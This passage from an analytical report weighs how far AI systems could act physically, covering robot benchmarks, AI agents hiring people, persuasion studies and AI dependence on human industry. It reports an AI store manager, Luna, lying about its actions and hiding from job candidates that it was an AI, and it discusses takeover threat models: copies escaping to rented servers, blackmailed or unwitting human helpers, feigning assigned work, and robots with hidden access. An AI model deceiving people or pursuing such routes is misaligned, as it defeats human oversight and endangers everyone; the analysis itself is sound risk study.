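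Claude Opus 5.5 also completed nearly half of 80 separate steps, even though it finished so few whole jobs. The testers set up a correct starting position for each separate step. In a whole job, the model had to continue from whatever it had left behind, perhaps a cup slightly out of place or coffee grounds not pressed firmly enough. Such small errors build up, so a benchmark of short tasks can make a robot seem closer to doing paid work than it is.

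### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind got a much higher score from a specialized system on a working production line. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a new robot policy on November 10, calling it the company's most capable. Google DeepMind tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line would need them. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

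This is useful factory work, and the robot did it without a person steering. The job also suits a robot, because the brackets are rigid and the robot only has to pick them up and place them correctly, not fasten or fit them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or whether the robot kept up with the line. The 96 percent could be the success rate for whole containers or for individual brackets. If it is for individual brackets, a container of ten would be entirely right only about two times in three, since 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

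People had also prepared the system for the job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of additional training with a marked improvement and said that performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is a short time for setting up an industrial robot, but the additional training makes the result hard to compare with tests in which a general model attempts a task for the first time.

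Google DeepMind tried the policy on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports large gains over the previous model on some tasks. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. So the specialized policies, which a general model can direct, are improving as well.

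### Why the scores differ so much

The table gives the best result by a general model in the autumn tests that reported one, from highest to lowest.

| Test | Setting | What the robot had to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Block into bowl | Real arm | One loose placement | 95% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid | Ten household and industrial tasks, after practice | 61% |
| RoboColiseum, manipulation | Simulated robots | Doors, pouring, shelves | 46.7 points |
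| Ember-0 | Real two-armed robot | 16 tasks, including cloth and tools | 41% |
| Robots' Last Exam, floating grippers | Simulation | Whole jobs | 31% |
| Puzzle piece into slot | Real arm | One exact placement | 10% |
| Robots' Last Exam, robot body | Simulation | Whole jobs | 0% |

Whether a test used real or simulated robots explains little of this spread, since both groups include high and low scores. Robots' Last Exam checked its simulator by running the same control programs on a real robot, which poured water, wiped a whiteboard and lifted a rubbish bag. The real robot succeeded in 85.6 percent of attempts, and its rate on each task was 8 to 13 points lower than in the simulator. RoboColiseum's results have an 89.5 percent correlation with those on real robots, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, although that article reads like an advertisement for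 the platform. A high correlation would mean that models which do well in simulation also tend to do well in reality, but not that their success rates are equal. The three simple tasks in Robots' Last Exam also can't establish that its simulator is accurate for a task like making a latte.

Clean simulations can leave out the poor camera images that robots encounter in reality. RoboColiseum tested models with dropped frames, a partly blocked lens and added noise. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Claude Opus 5.5 still scored about 76. Models that look similar in laboratory tests could therefore perform very differently in a dusty workshop.

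Precision matters more. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19 times when asked for a loose fit but only twice when asked for an exact one. The body matters too. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs with floating grippers but none when it had to deal with a robot's joints and base. Berman and colleagues had found the same dependence in July, using a trained policy instead of floating grippers. They warn that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with a competent controller, which any company that puts a model in a robot would probably provide.

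Practice raises scores, but it helps most when the task is short. Berman and colleagues had models plan a robot dog's whole route through an L-shaped hallway using a map but no camera. Mythos Preview did well after one example. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after 20 practice runs. The five practice runs in the humanoid test may therefore explain some of the success on the piano and the abacus, but they did not help with the laundry.

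The information a model receives during a job also affects its success. In RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 90 percent of ten tasks when the control software reported how far each movement had missed its target. Without those reports, it succeeded at 80 percent and needed about twice as many decisions. Without a record of its earlier actions, it solved two of four block-fitting layouts instead of all four. In some attempts it picked up the block but then kept repeating almost the same failed placement. The people who write the control software can evidently change a model's score without changing the model.

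Most of these percentages don't account for speed. Astra spent an average of 65 minutes on a block-fitting task when it had its full record of earlier actions. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models were computing, because controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second and the models produced at most 0.4. Success rates measured with the simulator paused are therefore poor evidence of how well the models would do on fast tasks. For work that can wait, such as overnight laboratory experiments, slowness mainly adds expense.

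### How quickly the gap is closing

The company Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a scale on which a lead of *D* points means that a policy has odds of

10^(*D*/400)

of outscoring its rival on the same benchmark. A lead of 400 points therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points gives 100 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra has about 800 points more than π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024.

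The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Over a year, the slower pace would multiply the odds by about 5 and the faster one by more than 1,000. But the faster trend covers less than three months, and much of the gain came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points within eight days, a fivefold increase in the odds. Two more such releases could confirm the faster trend, but a winter without further gains would largely erase it.

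The odds also compare each policy only with π0, an older one, so a policy could beat π0 nearly every time and still fail at most tasks. Playground's figures on task completion are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo's real-robot benchmark, the best general model fully succeeds about one time in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees.

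Those costs include the failures. At one success in ten, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12, so a model that almost always succeeded would need about a tenth of the time and money per finished task, even if it moved no faster. Playground estimates that this model family would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks within a year at the recent pace, and about a quarter at the slower one. The lower estimate seems the safer basis for planning a business, but the higher one is the greater concern for anyone relying on robots to stay clumsy.

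Playground also offers evidence that physical competence comes with general ability. Across 21 language models, those with better scores on coding tests usually did better with robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). That makes sense, since these models control robots partly by writing code. Consistent with this, Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills before its second experiment with the robot dog.

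The newest leading models, however, are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground suggests that some laboratories may now train their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results can't settle the question. If so, general ability gives a model some physical skill, and specific training can add much more. The recent pace of improvement would then depend partly on what companies choose to train for, and it could slow once they have made the easy gains.

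At the end of 2026, general models are much better at working out what should happen in a physical scene than at making it happen. On RoboColiseum, the best general models score higher than specialized policies in understanding but at least 16 points lower in manipulation. An AI that had to run robots by itself would be slow and would often fail at close fits, soft materials and long jobs. This supports the claim that a very capable AI may lack physical competence today. It is weaker evidence that this lack will persist, even where progress has stalled. Playground found no measurable improvement on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leader's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months.

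## Acting in the physical world through people, money and networks

An AI that can't run a lathe may still be able to hire a machine shop. How much protection we get from robots being clumsy therefore depends on what an AI could do through people, money and computer networks.

### A population of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sets out this reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He considers what would happen if AI systems turned against people and coordinated with one another, but leaves aside why they might turn. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

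Karnofsky thinks the danger exists even without the superintelligence that other versions of the argument rely on, one that can invent new weapons or manipulate people at will. He considers an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, about as well as a skilled professional. There could be very many of these systems, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

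Karnofsky takes figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations, while each running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the model could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power, so their number might reach billions.

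These inputs are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million copies. The earnings estimate is more doubtful. We can't multiply one professional's salary by the number of copies, because hundreds of millions of new programmers and traders would push down the price of programming and compete for the same trading opportunities.

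People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but argues that the AI systems would look for somewhere to run where nobody would shut them down. Human allies might rent servers and buy property for them, so that everything officially belonged to people. The allies might do this for money, for a promise of good treatment later, or because they were being blackmailed. Or the systems might exploit security holes in their developer's computers and only appear to be doing their assigned work. From there they could earn more money, recruit more people, develop weapons, and have factories build robots with hidden access.

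Karnofsky expects people to do much of this for AIs, by putting them in charge of vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones because doing so is profitable. Keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger. It would leave what Karnofsky, borrowing from Carl Shulman, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because a single escaped copy would have little competition for the world's spare computers.

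Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. If we would worry about them, we should worry about AI systems in the same position. The comparison makes it hard to dismiss such systems merely because they lack bodies. But it doesn't show how many people on Earth would agree to work for the other planet, or how much they would get done before somebody noticed. The argument also depends on AI systems taking the same side. If many of them stayed loyal to their users, they could help defend against the others.

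Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list similar channels in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might pay, blackmail or trick people, or ask its users for help. It might hack into robots or persuade someone to hand them over, and AI companies might put it in charge of robots without being asked. A superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

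Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples have already happened. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to win supporters. Another language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that people will act on what a chatbot tells them and can become attached to it, but complaining online or going out to see a parade takes little effort, so they don't show that an AI could direct those people. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison, but those bosses had usually built the organizations before they went in, and their associates knew and feared them.

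### From a plan to a finished job

Delegation involves four steps. The AI makes a plan, it pays or persuades somebody to carry it out, that person does the work, and the AI checks the result. Any step can fail. If the AI wants a pump built, its drawings may include a part that nobody can machine. The AI may have no money, or a bank may refuse it an account because it can't prove who it is. The machinist may turn down the job, do it badly, keep the payment or call the police. Finally, the AI may accept a bad pump because it sees only what people show it, and a photograph can show that the pump matches the drawing without showing whether it holds pressure.

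Hiring more people solves only some of these problems. Suppose each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If the AI sends the same drawings to ten machine shops, at least one will almost certainly do its part. But the drawings are still wrong 20 percent of the time, so the overall chance of success can't rise above 80 percent. To do better, the AI has to find out what went wrong and change the plan, which requires honest and detailed reports from people on site.

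People can correct a bad plan in a way that a robot arm usually can't. For example, a good machinist will phone to say that a bolt hole is in the wrong place. An AI that hires people gets some of their judgment as well as their labor, as long as they want the job to succeed.

RentAHuman, a website for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. Its listings give some idea of how employers check that work has been done. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings from late May, all but one from this site. Of these, 48.5 percent asked for action in the physical world. To prove completion, 57.8 percent asked for written confirmation, 37.1 percent for a photo, 26.6 percent for a video, and 10.7 percent for evidence of the worker's location. Workers supply this evidence themselves. It's probably good enough to confirm that somebody put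 up a poster, but much less so to confirm that a machine will keep running for years.

### What happened when AI agents hired people

Willing workers seem easy to find. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 RentAHuman listings on February 20, about two weeks after the site opened. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Employers had posted 99 of the listings through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. People can use these connections too, so the employers weren't necessarily AIs.

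There is much less evidence of finished work. Only 37 of the listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those had no record that anyone had filled the position. One of the researchers tried a simple task, following an Instagram page, and sent in a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. By the time of YeckehZaare's study, 404 of the 779 listings were marked as cancelled, although that doesn't mean that work on them had failed. The sites labeled only 72 of the employers' listings as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. As far as the labels show, people posted most of the listings, even on a site that advertised itself as a place for AI to hire people.

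In Futurism, Wilkins describes how a reporter named Rogers looked for work on RentAHuman. One AI employer sent so many messages that Rogers said they "gave me the ick", and it began writing to Rogers's work email. The last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be an advertising campaign for an AI business. Wilkins concludes that AI agents are severely lacking as middlemen. This fits Rogers's experience, but the site was only weeks old, and longer experiments give a better picture.

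Andon Labs, which created the butter-delivery test for robots, has run several. Stan (2026) describes its San Francisco shop in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of setting up a profitable shop there. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company card and an internet connection. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

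Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. According to Fortune (2026), the café's lead agent posted job advertisements, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help. These agents therefore had little trouble getting strangers to take on physical work, the step that Lee and others might expect to stop an AI. Luna sometimes used deception to make hiring easier. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary on daily.dev, notes that Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them.

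The agents had more trouble running a business after they had hired people. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions scheduling problems and large unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a short machine-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of a system error. Willison (2026) recounts that Mona, the Stockholm agent, ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected to the eggs, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

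Luna also struggled to keep track of its own decisions. It lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training for a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. By August the shop had not made a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), posted in September, described the shop in its subtitle as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

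Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a version of Claude called Claudius sold goods to the company's employees, began just as badly. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, which was good at finding suppliers but made too many mistakes to run the shop. In the second phase, Claudius had better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Better software and further work on the system turned a failing shop into a working one, so the early failures are poor evidence of a lasting limit. In addition, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older and weaker than the models that led the robot tests this autumn.

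People can manipulate an AI employer too. According to Slashdot's post, Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it. An AI with a secret project would have to deal with workers who lie about what they have done, and it could hardly sue them.

Andon Labs also supplied what is hardest for an AI to get by itself. It signed the lease, provided the money and legally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay. Luna has shown that an AI can direct people when a real company provides this support. An AI acting against its developer's wishes would have to steal that support or find a person willing to provide it, which is why Karnofsky's scenarios depend so much on human allies.

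### Whether an AI could find loyal accomplices

In an article in Understanding AI, Lee argues that an AI might trick some gullible people into sending it money or confidential information, but that a takeover would need co-conspirators who would help for months or years and keep it secret from their friends and families. Lee argues that we trust old friends more than strangers, and that conversations in person usually persuade us better than calls or emails. An AI has no friends or family and can't meet anyone in person, so it's hard to see how it would inspire such loyalty in many people.

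The best evidence on how well AI persuades strangers comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

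The human persuaders included the 87 best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows by how many points each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

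| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the number of such claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. This partly supports Lee, since an AI could not present that much text to a friend over dinner. But even the restricted AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a developer could run millions of copies of it.

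In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So AI can affect what people do with real money as well as what they tell researchers, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice.

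The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. One persuasive conversation evidently doesn't create the kind of commitment Lee has in mind.

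An AI trying to recruit somebody could keep talking to them, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated contact in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

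Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Those who did hear the arguments also changed their views little. Adjusting for how many people the assigned argument reached raises the effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income,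 compared with 212 in the open group.

The covert group was slightly more likely than people with the normal chatbot to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues say that they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably have more effect, but would also be easier to catch.

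These results are evidence against the popular fear that a chatbot could gradually win over its users without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about recruitment. An AI looking for helpers could ask openly for help while hiding its purpose, and open persuasion is what worked in these experiments. It also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If one user in 100,000 would do almost anything for a chatbot, a system with 100 million users would have 1,000 potential accomplices. They would be useful only if some of them also had the right skills, money or access, and neither experiment measured how many such people exist. Nobody in either study had to break the law, keep a secret or give up months of work.

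Keeping a secret gets harder with every person who knows it. Suppose *n* people know about a plan for *m* months, and each has an independent chance *q* of revealing it in any month. The chance that it stays secret is

(1 − *q*)^(*nm*)

If 20 people each have a 1 percent chance of leaking each month, the chance that none of them leaks in two years is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1 percent. Lee's argument is therefore strong against any plan that requires many knowing accomplices. Being very persuasive doesn't help an AI much, because one accomplice's change of heart can ruin the plan.

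### Helpers who don't know what they are helping

Most workers don't need to know what their work is for, so they can be hired for ordinary pay and don't have to be loyal. A machine shop can make a pump housing without asking where the pump will go, and a courier doesn't need to know what is in the package. If not knowing the purpose cuts each person's chance of leaking to 0.01 percent a month, the same 20 people have about a 95 percent chance of going two years without a leak.

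The Manhattan Project, Lee's own example, also illustrates this. Many of its workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, but they knew they were working for their government during a war. The government could guard the sites and silence questions in ways that an anonymous customer can't.

Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman, an online job site, already see the description of a task but not the goal behind it. Workers also can't rely on the site to tell them whether an AI is hiring them. Its records labeled 300 of the 303 employers' listings as human, including all 99 that came through software connections.

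Dividing up the work makes the job harder for the AI. It has to split the job into pieces that look innocent, then bring them together and make sure they fit. Luna was bad at this kind of long-term organization. Workers who don't know the purpose can't use their judgment to correct the plan, as the baristas could with the eggs. Somebody also has to put the finished parts together eventually, and that person may recognize the result.

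Suppliers, banks and job sites can also look for suspicious patterns that no individual worker would see. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The rules targeted abuses such as account fraud and impersonation, which are easier to spot than an order for ordinary machine parts. The researchers also tested the rules on listings they had already read, so the rules might do worse on new ones. They found no such screening in place, though a site could adopt it at little cost.

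### Whether instructions can replace skill

If skilled people refuse to help, an AI might give detailed instructions to unskilled people instead. How well this works depends on the job. Almost anyone can follow directions to photograph a building, but people can't learn from a page of text the sense of touch that much manual work requires. A beginner needs practice, equipment and somebody who can see what went wrong. An AI watching through a camera could spot some mistakes, but it would miss much of what an instructor in the room notices.

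In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, help from Claude halved the time beginners needed, but most of that work was programming, where a model can write the code itself. We should expect less benefit when beginners have to do the difficult part by hand.

The lack of transferable skill matters little for most ordinary work, because an honest customer can hire a machinist. It matters more for dangerous projects. The laboratory assistants whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would need enough training to do the work, and that training might let them recognize what they were making. An untrained person would be less likely to recognize it but also less likely to succeed. Better AI instructors would weaken this protection by letting people do work they don't understand.

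### Attacks through computer networks

An AI could also affect machines directly by breaking into the computers that control them. Lee asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important attacks of this kind in the 15 years before 2023 and received three examples:

- In 2010, a computer worm, which many people attribute to the US or Israeli government, slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium.
- In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine. Utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers.
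- In 2021, an attack on the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline stopped its gasoline deliveries to the southeastern United States for a few days and caused brief shortages.

Lee writes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

A hundred times as many attacks would mean 300 in 15 years, or about one every two and a half weeks. If each were ten times as damaging, an attack like the one in Ukraine would leave two million people without power. That seems worse than a "nuisance", but Lee is right that humanity would survive it. Defenders would also have AI to help them find and fix security holes.

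But the calculation assumes that future attacks would resemble past ones. Each of the three affected only one program, region or company, so the rest of the world could carry on and send help. Twenty attacks spread over a year are much easier to handle than twenty on the same day, when every repair crew is busy and each failure makes the others harder to fix. The large population of coordinated AI systems that Karnofsky describes could attack many places at once, which human hackers have rarely had the staff to do.

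The attackers' aims also limited the damage. Whoever attacked Iran apparently wanted to slow its nuclear program, and the criminals who attacked Colonial wanted a ransom, which a destroyed company could hardly have paid. We can learn little from attacks with limited aims about an attacker that wanted to do as much harm as possible. No such attacker has yet had the skill to try, so the absence of a worse disaster is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

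The quick recovery in Ukraine depended on workers who could run the grid without its computers. If utilities automate those jobs, or an attack damages equipment that takes months to replace, an outage could last weeks instead of hours. Outages could also last that long if AI-controlled vehicles and robots became common, because an intruder could then use the machines as well as switch them off. These risks are a good reason to follow Lee's advice and keep human workers on site. How reassuring the record is in ten years will depend on whether companies keep paying those workers even though the computers almost never fail.

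## Whether AI could build and run an industry without people

An AI that hires a machine shop depends on the machinist and on the people who supply the shop with steel and electricity. If it killed everyone, it would lose all this help. Some skeptics therefore think that even a hostile superintelligence would have good reason to keep humanity alive, at least until machines could run a whole industry by themselves.

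### Why AI systems need people

AI models run on chips in data centers, which need electricity. People operate the power plants, repair the lines and make the spare parts. The chips also wear out. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an AI Impacts post about "transformative AI", gives graphics processors, which run most AI models, a working life of about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, they are scattered around the world, and their engineers learn much of the job through apprenticeship. The companies also rely on miners, sailors and truck drivers. An AI that killed everyone would stop when the power failed, and even with power it would eventually run out of working chips.

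Lee argues in Understanding AI that the internet would soon stop working if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, because their staff constantly fix things that break. Few robots can mend an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and robots need people to repair them too. Lee concludes that an AI takeover would have to be gradual and take decades.

Richards and colleagues think that we would be as important to a superintelligence as oxygen-producing plants are to us, and that cooperation is therefore far more likely than competition. The AI might decide that people were unnecessary only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centers, internet cables and the logistics that connect them.

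An AI that depended on us would have a reason to keep enough people alive and working, but it could still treat them very badly. Similarly, we need plants, but we clear forests, breed crops to suit ourselves and grow them where we like.

### Why thinking can't replace factories and experiments

Lee's example of Leo Szilard shows that having the idea for an atomic bomb was very different from being able to build one. Lee also imagines a modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years, who would probably starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. Modern machines depend on other machines, which depend on others in turn, and an expert who knew how they all worked still wouldn't have them. But an AI would start in a much better position than the time traveler because the factories already exist.

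Experiments also take time, however fast the scientist thinks. Suppose a project takes ten years, with half the time spent thinking and half spent building equipment and running experiments. If an AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would still take five years. More generally, if physical work takes up a share *e* of the time and the AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the project goes faster by a factor of

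1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*e*. But *e* isn't fixed, because a better scientist can choose more informative experiments and waste fewer of them on bad ideas. If the AI needed only a tenth as much physical work, the five years would shrink to six months. Good judgment helps much less when an experiment is slow by nature, such as a test of whether a material lasts 20 years.

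Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* adds that physics limits how much better machines can get. If we all woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and we would have no more energy. Most of our machines and energy technology already achieve 15 to 40 percent of the maximum possible efficiency, so they could become 2.5 to 6.7 times as efficient, which is one to three doublings.

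This limits what each machine can do with its energy, but not how many machines there are. Vinding accepts that we could build more machines and power plants, but thinks our existing technology and energy supply would severely constrain the effort. As evidence, Vinding points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly.

Growth may have been slow over the past few decades because computers could not do physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. Binder thinks this would change once machines could do the work. If that is right, past growth is a poor guide to how fast an economy could grow if it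 could manufacture its own workers.

### Which AI systems the dependence would restrain

An AI's need for people restrains it only if it understands that need and cares about surviving. Otherwise, it might kill everyone by mistake, or without caring what happened to it afterward, and later break down itself. The AI Impacts post compares this to murder-suicide.

A commenter on the post imagines an AI that acts like a movie villain, seizing computers, power and communications without planning ahead. When it needs maintenance, nobody is left to do it. Such an AI would have to be capable of causing a catastrophe yet overlook its own power supply. This may be possible because AI abilities are uneven, though it sounds unlikely. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, could hire staff but lost track of its own attendance policy for months.

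The argument also doesn't apply when people use AI to do harm, because a group that wants to start a pandemic doesn't need its AI to keep running after the victims die.

An AI that did want to survive could wait until machines had replaced most of the essential workers. It might not have to wait for the rest, because it would need new chips only when the old ones wore out. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organization METR, Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Chips that last five to seven years would fail long before then. But an AI with no customers to serve could run a tenth of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares. If the unused chips didn't deteriorate, the supply would last 50 to 70 years. The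 AI would still need electricity and a way to replace broken parts, so the spare chips would give it more time but wouldn't make it independent.

Alternatively, an AI could keep people working. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Being able to stop work would give them bargaining power, but they would have to act together, while the AI could reward or threaten them one at a time.

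### How many people AI still needs

Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centers and power plants to run the chips. They would also have to repair everything, including themselves.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how soon AI could build and run an industry without people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but nobody has yet mapped what those people do. She would like researchers to do this and track how the number changes, because an AI could hardly coerce tens of millions of workers but might manage with a few hundred who were frightened or willing.

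The number of people industry needs could fall without any AI planning it, because companies save money by automating. Cotra expects chipmakers and AI companies to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Richards and colleagues see each major step as a chance for people to intervene, but a company that automates a mine will usually be thinking about its costs.

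Lee expects the last few jobs to be the hardest to automate. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a task cheaply if a person brings it the parts, so it makes sense to automate 95 to 99 percent of the work and hire people for the rest. Those people can't all work in one place, because a factory that needs metal from a mine in Chile may need somebody at that mine.

Chip factories are an especially difficult case because their workers know things nobody has written down. The blogger dnhkng argues in *Silicon Leash* that AI will depend on such knowledge for at least a decade, and that even total surveillance wouldn't reveal why an expert feels something is wrong with a production run. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to learn by trial and error, as people once did. Trial and error is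 slow and expensive in a chip factory, but a company that already runs one can spend years recording what its experts do before it tries to replace them.

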